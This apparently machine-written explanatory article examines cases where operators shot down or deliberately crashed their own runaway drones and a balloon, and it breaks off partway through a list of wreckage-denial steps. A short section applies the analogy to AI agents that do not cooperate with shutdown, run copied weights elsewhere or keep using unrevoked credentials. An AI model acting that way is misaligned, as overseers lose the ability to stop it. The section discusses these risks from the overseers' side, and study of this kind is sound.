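# Destroying one's own runaway autonomous system as a last resort

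## What it means to destroy one's own runaway system

On 13 September 2009, a US Air Force fighter pilot shot down one of the Air Force's own MQ-9 Reaper drones over northern Afghanistan. The drone's operators could no longer control it and, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, it was on course to leave Afghan airspace.

The Reaper had become a runaway system, an uncrewed or autonomous system that keeps operating after its operators can no longer direct or stop it. Militaries and launch operators have destroyed their own drones, rockets and satellites for this reason, usually after less drastic measures had failed. A similar problem arises with AI agents, programs that can act on computer networks for long periods without supervision and may not stop on command. An agent is a very different target from an aircraft. Applying the military cases to agents first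 requires identifying which of those cases involved a real loss of control.

### How operators lose control of a drone

Crews fly large military drones from a ground control station, which may be on another continent. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017), on the crash of an MQ-1 Predator in January 2016, describes a pilot who controls the aircraft and a second crew member who operates the sensors and weapons. Their commands travel by direct radio while the aircraft is in the station's line of sight, and by satellite when it is farther away. Crews also hand aircraft over to one another. In December 2024, one crew launched a Reaper from a site in the US military's European area and soon passed it to another crew at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*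 (2025).

Operators have positive control as long as they can send commands that the aircraft carries out. Harwood's *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* defines the term slightly more loosely, as the ability to establish connections and send control inputs. The stricter definition is better because a crew can keep sending commands that have no effect on the aircraft. During the January 2016 accident, the crew still received video from the Predator and watched it descend regardless of their control inputs.

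The simplest way to lose positive control is to lose the radio or satellite connection, which is called a lost link. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) glossary distinguishes the uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, from the downlink, which carries the aircraft's status back to the pilot, and losing either counts as a lost link. Without the uplink, the pilot cannot steer. If only the downlink fails, commands may still reach the aircraft, but the pilot cannot see their effect.

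Operators prepare for link failure with a lost-link procedure, a pre-programmed behaviour such as circling at a set point or flying home. The details differ by aircraft and mission. The FAA's *5-2-9 Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice to air traffic controllers, lists the minimum contents: a route, circling points, altitudes, communications procedures, and preplanned places to end the flight if recovery is not feasible. Some drones also automatically switch their transponders to code 7400, which shows controllers that the link is lost. Controllers then look up the procedure for that flight and coordinate other traffic so that the drone can follow it.

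A drone that follows such a plan is not a runaway, even though its pilot cannot control it, because its operators chose the route in advance and can predict where it will go. US aviation rules make a similar distinction. As the glossary defines it, a lost link leads to a predictable or planned manoeuvre. The FAA uses "flyaway", the nearest official term to "runaway", for an aircraft that the pilot cannot control and that is not behaving in a predictable or planned way.

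Lost-link procedures fail for ordinary reasons. Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019) describes a Predator that flew from Incirlik in Turkey in August 2017, lost its satellite connection and crashed without starting its emergency mission, the Air Force's name for the procedure. In August 2010, operators lost contact with a US Navy helicopter drone, the MQ-8B Fire Scout, which should then have returned to its base in Maryland. Instead, it flew 32 kilometres in the wrong direction, into restricted airspace near Washington, DC, and the Navy blamed a software anomaly, FlightGlobal reported. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* describes a Reaper whose crew had not set an emergency mission before a failing battery cut the connection. The aircraft circled over water for more than two hours until it ran out of fuel.

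The January 2016 crash is more troubling because a single fault disabled both the control link and the emergency plan. The investigators concluded that the flight computer's memory had broken down. The aircraft automatically uploaded its emergency mission when the first warnings appeared, and the degraded software probably corrupted it. The computer then reset itself and most likely stopped receiving commands. The Predator began to fly the corrupted mission, towards a waypoint and an altitude that nobody had chosen, and gradually descended into the ground. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or action disables several safeguards at once.

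Crews can also misjudge which state they are in. In another Predator accident that the U.S. Air Force investigated, the crew lost the connection, switched to the other control position in the station and recovered it, but lost the downlink about five seconds later. They assumed that both links were down and that the aircraft was flying its emergency mission. But the uplink was still working, and the aircraft was taking commands from a control position with the throttle at idle. It descended until it hit the ground. The lost-link procedure did not start because the aircraft had not lost its uplink.

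### The order of safeguards

Put in order, the means of stopping a vehicle run from the most routine to the most drastic:

1. Normal command. The operators steer the vehicle, land it or switch it off. They need a working link and a vehicle that carries out what it receives.
2. Automatic safe behaviour. The vehicle's own computer flies the lost-link procedure. No link is necessary, but the computer and the stored plan have to be sound.
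3. Built-in destruct. A flight termination system, separate equipment on a rocket or drone, ends the flight on command or when the vehicle crosses set limits. Not every vehicle carries one.
4. Destruction from outside. Someone shoots the vehicle down or stops it by some other physical means.

The options lower on the list depend less on the vehicle to succeed, but they are more certain to lose it. A working lost-link procedure brings the aircraft home, while a missile destroys it, and the people firing the missile have to find the aircraft and reach it in time, which is not always possible. In May 2009 a Predator supporting US operations in Afghanistan lost its downlink and did not return to base. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) gives neither a crash site nor a cause.

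Normal command and automatic safe behaviour are both forms of cooperative shutdown, which works only if the system carries out an instruction. That instruction is either a command the system receives at the time or, in a lost-link procedure, one that the operators stored in it beforehand. External termination stops a system by means that do not depend on its cooperation, such as a missile or a power cut. "Cooperation" here does not imply willingness. A drone with a dead receiver fails to cooperate, and so would a program that was working to avoid shutdown.

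Built-in destruct equipment falls between the two. It travels on the vehicle, but it can work as external termination if its power supply, wiring and receiver are separate from the systems that have failed. The January 2016 Predator shows why this independence matters. On paper its operators had two safeguards, a command link and an emergency mission, but in practice they had only one because both depended on the same flight computer.

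Official language blurs the distinction somewhat. The FAA uses "flight termination" for any deliberate ending of a flight after an unrecoverable lost link, a loss of control or another dangerous failure. That includes a drone that navigates by itself to a preplanned termination point, even though it is still following its programming. The FAA also requires flight termination when operators cannot establish a positive link. The rule is sensible, but operators may have no way to carry it out. If the aircraft no longer follows its programming and carries no separate destruct equipment, somebody has to bring it down from outside or wait for the fuel to run out.

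Operators do not always move down the list in one direction. AVweb's *Fallout From The Runaway DC UAV* reports that while the Fire Scout was flying towards Washington, commanders considered whether to let it run out of fuel or shoot it down. Its operator then regained control by shifting to another ground control station. In the Reaper case, an Air Force spokesman said in Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* that the order to fire came only after the operators had exhausted every option for restoring positive control. Destruction is a last resort in the sense that other ways of regaining control have failed and waiting looks worse than shooting.

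### Four acts that news reports mix up

The phrase "military destroys its own drone" can describe four different acts. Only one, shooting down a vehicle that nobody controls, is external termination of a runaway.

Documented examples are scarce. For the period from the start of 2018 to June 2024, Drone Wars UK, which has tracked crashes of large military drones since 2010, lists only one loss as a shoot-down after control was lost, that of a Ukrainian Bayraktar TB2 (a Turkish-made armed drone) over Kyiv on 4 May 2023. The group says its list is almost certainly incomplete, and many entries record a shoot-down without identifying who fired, so the true number may be higher.

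A crew may also crash a drone on purpose while still in control of it. In December 2024, the Missouri crew's Reaper suddenly lost all thrust because its propeller had come uncoupled from the engine. The aircraft stayed in the air for almost 23 minutes, while the crew turned back towards the airport, worked through its checklists and picked out an area clear of people and property. The crew's supervisors then directed it to put the aircraft down in the sea. In an earlier case, U.S. Air Force supervisors told a crew to ditch a Reaper whose battery was nearly exhausted in the mountains. Neither aircraft could be saved, but neither was a runaway, because both responded to their crews. The cases still help show who gives the order, how much time there is, and how a crew chooses a place where the crash will hurt no one.

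Wreckage denial is the destruction of a system that has already come down, so that others cannot recover its technology or data. After an engine failure in August 2025, a Reaper crew made a forced landing on a flat, isolated patch of ground in the Middle East command area. Sensitive equipment was removed and the rest of the aircraft was blown up or otherwise demolished where it lay, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, which puts the loss at $23.6 million. The case has no bearing on how to stop a runaway system, but it shows that stopping a system and dealing with its remains are separate tasks.

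The remaining act is shooting down a friendly aircraft by mistake. In December 2024 the Syrian Democratic Forces, a Kurdish-led ally of the United States, mistook an American Reaper drone for a threat and shot it down, as Air Force Times' *Kurdish forces in Syria accidentally shot down US Reaper drone* (2024) reported. Friendly fire of this kind is not evidence about lost control, but anyone planning to destroy a runaway system has to worry about the same misidentification, particularly where several forces share an airspace and do not all know what the others are flying.

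The categories apply to acts, so one incident can involve more than one category. After the Reaper in Syria was mistakenly shot down, US forces salvaged some parts and demolished the rest of the wreck. The 2009 Reaper incident combined external termination with a crash that the aircraft carried out on command. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* reports that the missile knocked out the engine, and the drone's controller then regained control and steered it into a mountainside.

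### The question for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take many actions without a person approving each one. It might write and run programs, send messages or rent computing capacity. A trained model consists of a file of numbers called its weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. An agent usually also works with credentials, which are passwords, keys and tokens that give a person or program access to computer systems.

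Roughly the same order of safeguards applies to AI agents. Cooperative shutdown includes an instruction to stop and a routine in the agent's own software that halts it under set conditions. External termination includes cutting power to the machine and blocking its network connection from outside, though these act at different layers and may stop different things. The question is what the destruction of runaway drones, rockets and satellites implies for an AI agent that does not cooperate with shutdown and may have several copies, possibly in unknown locations or on other people's machines.

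The 2009 Reaper was a single aircraft. Its owner knew roughly where it was and where it was heading, and had a fighter that could reach it. Even if nobody had fired, it would have run out of fuel. An AI agent may have none of these limits. If someone has copied the weights, the model can run elsewhere after the first machine loses power. Any person or program holding credentials that were not revoked can still use them to access the same systems, and a program can keep running as long as its machine has power.

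## Shooting down a drone that no longer answers

Five attempts to shoot down a runaway aircraft are well enough known to compare. An American fighter crew hit the Reaper in 2009, Ukrainian air defences destroyed a Bayraktar TB2 over Kyiv in 2023, and a Russian fighter shot down a large combat drone, the S-70, over eastern Ukraine in 2024. Earlier attempts to shoot down a target drone over California in 1956 and a research balloon over Newfoundland in 1998 failed. The accounts vary widely in quality. The best technical account is of the balloon, because its scientists recovered the failed parts and published what they found.

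### The Reaper near the Tajik border

The Reaper was flying an armed combat mission when its controllers in the United States lost contact with it. The U.S. Air Force announced an investigation but gave no cause at the time. Most of the detail came out almost a year later, when The New York Times reported on Pentagon documents released by WikiLeaks. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's summary of that report, the controllers tried repeatedly to regain control while the aircraft flew on towards Tajikistan. It was shot down because it was armed, nobody could steer it, and it was about to enter Tajikistan's airspace.

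The Air Force sent an F-15E fighter from Bagram Airfield, and its crew fired a Sidewinder, a short-range heat-seeking missile. The missile stopped the Reaper's engine, but the controller regained control at the last minute and crashed it into a mountainside. In its original statement, the Air Force said only that a crewed aircraft "took proactive measures" and that the Reaper hit a mountain without injuring civilians or damaging their property.

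The later account makes the case less clear-cut. A Reaper can glide for some time without engine power, as one did after losing thrust in December 2024. After the missile hit, the 2009 aircraft might still have reached Tajikistan or come down on a village, depending on its height and its distance from the border. The controller's last command determined where it fell. It is unclear why control came back, and nobody could have counted on it.

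The Air Force's statement did not give the aircraft's value. As a rough comparison, Aerotech News put the value of a Reaper that crashed in November 2015 at $9.9 million.

### The S-70 over Donetsk

On 5 October 2024, people near Kostiantynivka, in the Donetsk region of eastern Ukraine, filmed one jet firing on another at close range and a shattered aircraft falling to the ground. The wreckage showed that it was a Sukhoi S-70 Okhotnik ("Hunter"), a Russian combat drone as big as a fighter and weighing more than 20 tonnes, according to the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*. It fell in Ukrainian-held territory, 16 to 20 kilometres from the front line, and Ukrainian forces collected the wreck.

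The evidence for what happened before the shot is weaker. Neither government had commented officially when the BBC published its account. Jennings reported in *Ukraine conflict* that Russian news channels had quoted unnamed defence ministry officials as saying that the S-70 malfunctioned during a test flight and that the crewed aircraft accompanying it shot it down for safety reasons. But photographs of the crash site showed munitions, including what looked like the nose of a glide bomb, so the flight was probably a combat mission or at least a test under combat conditions.

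Explanations of the failure are mostly guesses. Analysts told the BBC that the Russians had most likely lost control of the drone, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming. The War Zone's *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* (2024) quotes Fighterbomber, a Russian military blogger with good air force connections, who hoped that a component or the drone's software had failed, since the alternative was that Ukraine had taken control of it.

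In an assessment published on 15 October, Britain's Ministry of Defence said Russia had probably exhausted its attempts to regain control and waited until the last moment before firing, according to Euromaidan Press' *UK intel*. This is plausible, but it is an inference by a government that supports Ukraine. The fighter may have been part of the effort to regain control. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, a Kyiv-based aviation expert, suggested to the BBC that it could have been relaying signals from a ground station to the drone.

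Many commentators identified the fighter as a Su-57, Russia's newest type, which the S-70 is designed to work with. Jennings could not confirm this from the video. According to The War Zone, the weapon was a short-range air-to-air missile, and the most likely motive was to keep Ukraine from capturing a sensitive aircraft more or less intact.

If so, the shot achieved only part of its purpose. Ukrainian forces removed large, relatively intact pieces within hours. The Independent reported that Russia then fired an Iskander ballistic missile at the crash site, apparently too late to destroy the most useful parts. Ukraine's military intelligence service later said it had found Western-made components in the wreck. 112.ua's *What was found in the downed Russian UAV S-70 'Okhotnik'?* lists American, German and Swiss companies among the makers. It also gives the service's estimates that Russia had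 four prototypes and that the type cost about $15 million.

### The TB2 over Kyiv

At about 20:00 on 4 May 2023, a Ukrainian TB2 drone went out of control during a scheduled flight in the Kyiv region. The Ukrainian Air Force suspected a technical malfunction, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Bayraktar drone out of control was shot down over Kyiv* (2023). The drone was shot down because it was over a capital city. The Air Force's spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, said there had been no other option, but did not describe what the operators had tried.

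The Air Force used mobile fire groups, small teams in vehicles that hunt low-flying drones. Pictures and videos from that evening show a missile hitting the TB2, which explodes and falls, but The War Zone, in *Ukrainian TB2 Shot Down Over Kyiv By Friendly Forces*, could not identify the weapon. At least some of the wreckage landed among trees, where firefighters covered it in foam. The Air Force reported no casualties and, in its first announcement, gave no figure for the loss.

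A four-storey shopping centre also caught fire that evening, apparently miles from the shoot-down, and early reports blamed falling drone debris. Ihnat insisted, in Ukrinform's *Downed Bayraktar TB2 was only drone in Kyiv airspace*, that no other drone had been over the city. If he was right, either the debris came from the TB2 or the weapons Ukrainian forces fired at it, or the early reports had the cause wrong.

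The shooters may instead have mistaken the TB2 for a Russian drone. Russia had sent 24 attack drones against Ukraine the night before, many of them at Kyiv, and the city's defenders were on high alert. The War Zone found the official explanation entirely plausible but did not rule out friendly fire, because a TB2 in flight resembles some Russian drones. The case counts as the destruction of a runaway only if the Air Force's account is accurate.

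### 208 rockets over California

On the morning of 16 August 1956, the US Navy launched an F6F-5K from Point Mugu, on the coast of southern California. The aircraft was a Second World War Hellcat fighter that the Navy had converted into a radio-controlled target for a missile test. Over the Pacific, it did not respond to the controllers' commands. It then turned southeast, towards Los Angeles, and the Navy asked the Air Force for help. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Flightdeck Friday* reproduces the historian Peter Merlin's reconstruction of what followed.

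Two F-89D Scorpion interceptors took off from Oxnard Air Force Base, five miles from Point Mugu, and caught up with the Hellcat at 30,000 feet. They followed it over Los Angeles and waited for it to reach open country. The Scorpions had no cannon. Each carried 104 unguided Mighty Mouse rockets, which were meant to be fired in large numbers into a formation of Soviet bombers, so precision was not supposed to matter.

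A radar and computer were supposed to aim and release the rockets automatically. The crews could attack in level flight or in a turn, and they chose the turning mode because the Hellcat was almost always turning. The rockets repeatedly failed to fire because of a design fault in the fire-control system, according to The X-Hunters' *The Battle of Palmdale*. When the drone turned back towards Los Angeles, the crews gave up on the automatic system and decided to aim by hand. But the Air Force had removed their aircraft's gun sights a month earlier because they seemed unnecessary with automatic aiming.

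Each crew fired three salvos, of 42, 32 and 30 rockets. One of the first salvos passed just below the Hellcat, but none of the 208 rockets hit it.

The rockets started brush fires in three areas, which burned about 600 acres according to the fuller accounts and 1,000 according to the Santa Barbara Independent. Five hundred firefighters took two days to bring them under control. One fire came within 100 yards of an explosives plant. Another reached a refinery area and destroyed six storage tanks and two oil sumps, according to a press photograph caption in the Calisphere (1956) archive. In Palmdale, fragments went through two houses, and a rocket exploded in front of a car, shredding a tyre and punching holes in the bonnet and windscreen. Nobody was hurt. The rockets should have disarmed themselves as they slowed down after a miss, but at least some evidently had not.

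The Hellcat flew on until its fuel ran out. It spiralled down into empty desert eight miles east of Palmdale's airport, cutting three power lines just before it hit the ground.

In this case, the attempt to stop the runaway drone did far more damage than the drone itself. But as Merlin pointed out, the Navy had no way of knowing at the time that the aircraft would not fall on a home or business in Los Angeles.

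### The balloon that crossed the Atlantic

The 1998 case involved a helium balloon carrying about C$500,000 worth of instruments to study the chemistry of the ozone layer. Its operators had fitted it with several ways to end the flight, and all of them failed, even though a balloon is much simpler than a drone. *MANTRA* (Strong, Bailak and colleagues, 2005) describes the failures in detail.

The main device was a pair of aluminium blocks held against a central block by a wire cable, mounted between the balloon and the parachute. On a radio command, explosive cutters would sever the cable and allow the blocks to separate. The instruments would then descend by parachute while a ripcord tore the balloon open. The operators sent the command at 9:16 pm on 24 August, after a day of measurements over Saskatchewan. Data radioed from the balloon indicated that the cutters had fired and the cable was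 cut, but the blocks did not separate.

At 9:45 pm they tried to let the helium out through a valve. According to the telemetry, the valve was opening and closing normally, but the balloon did not come down. At 11:15 pm a timer triggered another attempt to cut the cable, which also failed.

The recovered equipment showed that the telemetry had been accurate. The cutters had fired and cut the cable, but one of the blocks had shifted 12 millimetres out of line and jammed under the weight of the payload. The timer was a poor backup because it could only cut the same cable again. The valve had also worked, but plastic from the ripcord, another safeguard, had apparently come loose inside the balloon and covered the opening. The operators had been monitoring whether each component moved, but they needed to know whether the balloon was descending.

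The balloon drifted east and passed out of radio range the next evening. By 27 August it had sunk to about 12.5 kilometres over the Gulf of St Lawrence, close to the altitude of transatlantic airliners, and air traffic controllers were routing flights around it. It was also about to leave Canada. *Runaway Canadian Science Balloon* (Weaver, 2023) explains that the international convention on civil aviation requires a country's permission before an uncrewed balloon enters its airspace. Transport Canada asked the military to step in.

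Two CF-18 fighters fired about 1,000 rounds of 20-millimetre ammunition at the balloon over the west coast of Newfoundland. According to Strong and colleagues, the pilots were trying to weaken the cables connecting the balloon to its payload. The balloon stayed up, though its instruments came back with damage from a bullet and shrapnel.

Lieutenant Colonel Steve Willis, a Canadian officer, explained that an almost stationary object is hard to hit from a fast jet (Finn, 1998, *Nato's finest lose track of balloon the size of St Paul's*). The cables were also a very thin target. The balloon would have been easier to hit, but hitting it might not have brought it down any sooner. The helium in a large research balloon is at nearly the same pressure as the air outside, so shell holes make it leak slowly rather than burst. An unnamed source told Finn that the military had not used missiles because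 a single one cost several hundred thousand dollars, close to the value of the instruments.

The balloon crossed the Atlantic and entered Norwegian and then Russian airspace. On 2 September it landed in the Åland Islands, in Finland, after travelling about 9,000 kilometres. The gondola carrying the instruments finally separated from the balloon about 150 metres above the surface. Finnish meteorologists recovered the payload, and all the instruments were reusable.

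### The cases side by side

| Case | What failed | What the operators tried first | Why they acted | Shooter and weapon | Result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper, Afghanistan, 2009 | Contact with the aircraft; original fault unclear | Repeated attempts to regain control | Tajik border ahead | F-15E, one Sidewinder missile | Engine knocked out; controller then flew it into a mountain | No figure for this aircraft; $9.9 million for one lost in 2015 |
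| S-70, Ukraine, 2024 | Probably control; cause disputed | Probably attempts to regain control | Probably to prevent capture | Russian fighter, short-range missile | Destroyed in flight; Ukraine recovered the wreck | About $15 million (Ukrainian estimate) |
| TB2, Kyiv, 2023 | Control; suspected technical fault | Not disclosed | Position over a capital | Mobile fire groups, missile of unknown type | Destroyed; wreckage fell among trees | Not disclosed |
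| Hellcat, California, 1956 | Response to radio commands | Radio commands | Course towards Los Angeles | Two F-89Ds, 208 unguided rockets | No hits; crashed in the desert without fuel | Old target drone; 600 to 1,000 acres burned |
| Balloon, Canada, 1998 | Release mechanism and helium valve | Cable cutters, valve, timer | Air traffic; about to leave Canada | Two CF-18s, about 1,000 cannon rounds | Hits without effect; landed in Finland | Minor damage to instruments worth C$500,000 |

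### Why five cases give no success rate

Three of the five known attempts brought the aircraft down, but that is too unreliable a basis for estimating how often shooting works. Nobody outside the armed forces concerned knows how many attempts there have been, and the known ones are not a fair sample. Attempts that the public sees or is affected by are more likely to become known than a missile fired at a stray drone over an empty sea. People filmed the shoot-downs at Kyiv and Kostiantynivka, rockets fired at the Hellcat fell on a town, and the balloon disrupted air traffic across the North Atlantic.

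Governments also choose what to disclose. The US Air Force lost a $26.1 million Reaper in September 2023 and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, did not reveal the loss until the accident report came out. The War Zone's article on the S-70 says the United States had to shoot down its own stray drones several times during the war on terror, but apart from the 2009 Reaper, these shoot-downs are hard to trace in public sources. Independent lists can fill only some of these gaps. For example, the Drone Wars UK database lists the operator of a military drone that crashed in Zagreb in March 2022 as "Ukraine or Russia".

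First reports can be wrong about who shot down what. After the S-70 fell, a Ukrainian official announced that Ukrainian forces had destroyed a Su-34, a crewed Russian bomber, according to AERONAUT.media. When the TB2 came down over Kyiv, the Ukrainian president's chief of staff at first called it an enemy drone, according to the EurAsian Times. In both cases the wreck or a later official statement corrected the first report, which might have gone uncorrected if the aircraft had fallen somewhere less accessible.

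A more recent incident may belong on the list, but the evidence is too weak to include it. *US Air Force Shoots Down Its Own MQ-9 Drone* (Anisimova, 2025) describes a Reaper that the Air Force intentionally destroyed off South Korea in November 2025 after a complete loss of communication. The article also reports that the crew started dumping fuel to stabilise the aircraft, which would normally require a working command link. The crew may still have had some control and crashed the drone on purpose, which would not count as shooting down a runaway.

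Even with a complete list of cases, calculating a success rate would require deciding what counts as success. The missile in 2009 hit its target, but a controller's command brought the drone down. The Russian pilot shot down the S-70, but Ukraine got the wreck. The Canadian pilots hit the balloon without stopping it. The weapons also range from unguided rockets of the 1950s to modern guided missiles, so an average would not describe any shooter's chances today.

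### What a shooter needs

The cases show that an attempt depends on having a shooter close enough to reach the runaway in time, which usually requires arrangements made before the failure. The S-70 had a fighter beside it, and Kyiv's air defences were already on alert. In 1956 the Navy was lucky to have an Air Force base nearby. The shooter must also be able to follow the runaway. To destroy the S-70, the Russian pilot had to fly within range of Ukrainian air defences, and Fighterbomber complained that Russia could have lost the fighter as well as the drone.

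A runaway vehicle can be difficult to find, and the failure that made it a runaway can also leave its owners unable to locate it. The Canadian balloon was about 100 metres tall, yet aircraft from three countries lost track of it. The US Navy first sent patrol planes with the wrong radar, Finn reported, and at one point observers thought the balloon had come down in the Arctic. Its operators could not help because they had stopped receiving its position once it drifted out of radio range.

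Small drones are even harder to shoot down. In December 2025, Turkish F-16s intercepted an unidentified drone that had approached from the Black Sea. *Turkish defense ministry describes tricky shoot-down of wayward drone* (Yaylali, 2025) reports that its altitude and speed were hard to determine and it showed up poorly on radar. Turkish forces had to combine data from radar, cameras, electronic warfare equipment and early-warning platforms to confirm its track. The drone was not one of Turkey's own, but the tracking problem would have been the same if it had been.

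Finally, the weapon has to suit the target. The Scorpions were among the most modern interceptors of 1956, but they carried a weapon designed for attacking groups of bombers and had no working way to aim it at a single aircraft. The CF-18s had accurate cannon, but their target could absorb the damage. In the three successful attempts, the shooters used missiles against aircraft with engines and wings, which a single hit can disable.

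Guided missiles fail too. In February 2024 a German frigate in the Red Sea fired two SM-2 missiles at an American Reaper that the ship's crew had mistaken for a threat, and both missed (Sprenger, 2024, *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate*). This Reaper was not a runaway, but it was the same type of aircraft that a single Sidewinder disabled in 2009.

With any weapon, the shooter has limited control over where wreckage and ammunition land. The Turkish drone broke into very small pieces that scattered over a wide area. Ihnat, speaking about the TB2, said an aircraft keeps flying for at least a few kilometres after being hit. The Scorpion crews waited for open country before firing, but their last rockets still came down on Palmdale.

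## Crashing a failing drone on purpose and demolishing the wreck

Crews sometimes deliberately crash a failing drone that they still partly control, because it cannot land and they may soon lose the control they have left. While they can still steer, they can choose roughly where it comes down, which anyone firing a missile at it cannot do. Over territory where others might reach the wreck first, a violent crash also leaves less for them to recover.

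### Using the control that is left

On 24 November 2015, a Reaper's generator failed over the US military's Middle East command area, leaving the aircraft on battery power. The aircraft, flown by a New York Air National Guard crew, was 80 minutes from its home airfield and 20 from another. Standing guidance required the crew to hand it over to the launch and recovery crew at the nearer airfield, who would land it from their own control station. According to US Air Force investigators, the handover came more than an hour after the failure, partly because the director of the operations centre was unavailable at first. The batteries still held enough power for a landing.

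The receiving crew had not calibrated its station properly for a Reaper. As soon as the crew took over, at about 14,000 feet, the propeller went into reverse thrust, a setting normally used to slow the aircraft on the ground. The Reaper stalled, lost its link and fell about 8,000 feet in under a minute. The original crew then regained control by satellite, but all three flight control assemblies had failed and nobody could have landed the aircraft. The mission crew coordinator suggested a controlled crash. An instructor took over from the trainee pilot and steered the Reaper into unpopulated ground, about two minutes after the handover between crews.

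The Reaper was out of control for part of those two minutes, but by the end it was at least partly responding to its crew again. Air Combat Command, which oversees the Air Force's combat aircraft, called the loss an intentional crash. The procedure for getting the aircraft down safely caused the damage, and the generator failure alone would probably not have destroyed it.

A Predator crew also crashed its aircraft on purpose, after a simpler failure. U.S. Air Force investigators found that the engine lost power after the crew missed a step on the overheating checklist. Higher headquarters authorised the crash, and the pilot then flew the aircraft into the ground.

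### Hard landings and soft ones

In June 2020, a crew flying a Reaper over Africa noticed that the aircraft had far less fuel than it should. The sensor operator turned the main camera on the aircraft and saw fuel leaking heavily from the fuselage. About 43 minutes after discovering the problem, the crew turned for base at maximum speed, but the aircraft did not have enough fuel to get there.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Crew Ordered to Crash MQ-9 in Africa in June 2020*, the regional air operations centre ordered a crash that would "minimize chances of a successful recovery effort". In the magazine's paraphrase, the crew was to hit the ground as hard as possible. When the fuel ran out, the pilot glided towards a chosen point and gained speed on the way down. The loss was $11.29 million.

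A crash of this kind serves the same purpose as wreckage denial without anyone having to travel to the wreck, but it is less reliable. An impact may leave some components intact, and a wreck with empty tanks is less likely to burn. Nobody recovered the Reaper, and the magazine does not mention any check on what survived.

A liaison officer gave the opposite instruction to the crew of the Reaper lost on 31 August 2025, telling them to make a soft landing to preserve the aircraft, U.S. Air Force investigators found. The aircraft was returning from a 19-hour mission, its first since an engine change, when a fault in the fuel control unit starved the engine of fuel. The officer gave the instruction after two automatic and two manual restart attempts had failed. The crew changed its landing site several times, looking for flat ground away from people, and came down with the landing gear extended.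 The gear collapsed on impact.

The aircraft had landed near the intended spot, still carrying its weapons. The investigators said its sensitive equipment was removed and the rest demolished because of the circumstances and location of the landing, but they did not say who did the work or how.

The soft landing did not save the Reaper, but it let people on the ground remove equipment before destroying anything, which would have been harder after a deliberate high-speed impact. The risk of a soft landing is that if nobody friendly can reach the site in time, someone else could take a largely intact aircraft.

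### A crash that first looked like a shoot-down

On 5 July 2016, a Reaper drone crashed in northern Syria. The first official account seems to describe the destruction of a runaway drone. According to U.S. Air Forces Central Command's *MQ-9 crashes in northern Syria* (2016), the crew lost positive control during a combat mission, and coalition aircraft destroyed the drone, which was "not in enemy hands".

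U.S. Air Force investigators later reported that the Reaper's engine had suddenly lost all thrust because its fuel control unit failed. The crew switched off the autopilot, turned away from inhabited areas and tried for about 12 minutes to restore power. They then shut down the engine and pitched the nose down to gain speed, so that the impact would damage the aircraft as much as possible. The Reaper hit open ground at 184 knots (about 340 kilometres per hour), 15 minutes after the engine failed. The crash destroyed the aircraft and its two missiles, a loss of $15.9 million.

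The investigators withheld the location, but the date and aircraft type match the earlier statement. They ruled out hostile fire and a fault in the control link. Air Force Special Operations Command made these findings public in *MQ-9A abbreviated AIB report released*, almost eleven months after the crash.

The two accounts may be compatible. Coalition aircraft could have bombed the wreck after the crew crashed the drone, and whoever drafted the first statement may have counted a dead engine as a loss of positive control. But the investigators mentioned no air strike and treated the impact as the cause of the drone's destruction. They also found that the crew could steer it almost to the ground. A list of runaway shoot-downs compiled from first statements would probably have included this case by mistake.

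### Two losses in one week

Neither of the two Reapers lost in December 2024 was a runaway that its owner shot down. On 9 December, Syrian partner forces fired on one by mistake and US forces later destroyed the remains, according to a single unnamed US official quoted by the defence reporter Stephen Losey.

The crew ditched the Reaper with the uncoupled propeller in the Mediterranean on 16 December. They had received a warning of metal in the engine oil and decided not to attempt a restart, according to the U.S. Air Force investigators. The loss was $13.15 million, and nobody recovered the aircraft.

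### The loss off Kunsan

The Reaper that came down off South Korea on 24 November 2025 is harder to classify because the Air Force has confirmed very little. The 8th Fighter Wing's *MQ-9 involved in incident off the shore of Maldo-Ri Island* (2025) gives the time as about 4:35 am and mentions no injuries or damage to public property. The aircraft belonged to a squadron at Kunsan Air Base, and the wing described the event only as an "incident" under investigation.

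The idea that the Air Force destroyed the Reaper on purpose rests on weak sources. Lee, in *U.S. Reaper drone crashes into sea between Korea and China, cause unknown*, cites unnamed military sources who said that the drone had technical trouble and became uncontrollable. Unidentified "onlookers" told Lee only that the US military may then have brought it down deliberately. Lee's article also cites the Congressional Research Service for a Reaper price of $300 million or more, while Stars and Stripes (2025) cites the same service for a price of about $30 million.

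If the crew did bring the aircraft down, they must still have had some control over it. Otherwise, somebody else would have had to shoot it down, and Lee does not mention a shooter. An accident report could settle the question, but the Air Force does not appear to have published one. The delay alone means little, because the report on the August 2025 loss did not come out until 13 August 2026, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2026).

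By December 2025, US and South Korean forces had recovered the aircraft, with help from South Korea's army, navy and coast guard. The wreck was in friendly waters, so the Air Force had more reason to recover it for investigators than to destroy it.

### The steps of wreckage denial

Where others might get to a wreck, its owner has to do more than set off explosives. The cases point to five steps:

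1. **Locate the wreck.** The owner needs the aircraft's last position or somebody watching it come down. A Reaper that keeps transmitting during its descent narrows the search. In August 2025 the crew lost the link only below 2,000 feet, close to the landing site it had chosen.
2. **Reach it.** A ground team needs transport, protection and access to the territory, and it has to arrive before anyone else. Russia failed on timing with the S-70, from which Ukrainian forces took large pieces within hours. An air strike does not require a team on the ground, but an aircraft still has to get within range.
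3. **Remove what matters.** The team must know which components are sensitive and have the time and tools to take them out. Live weapons make the work more dangerous. If nobody can reach the wreck on foot, the owner has to skip this step and rely on destruction.
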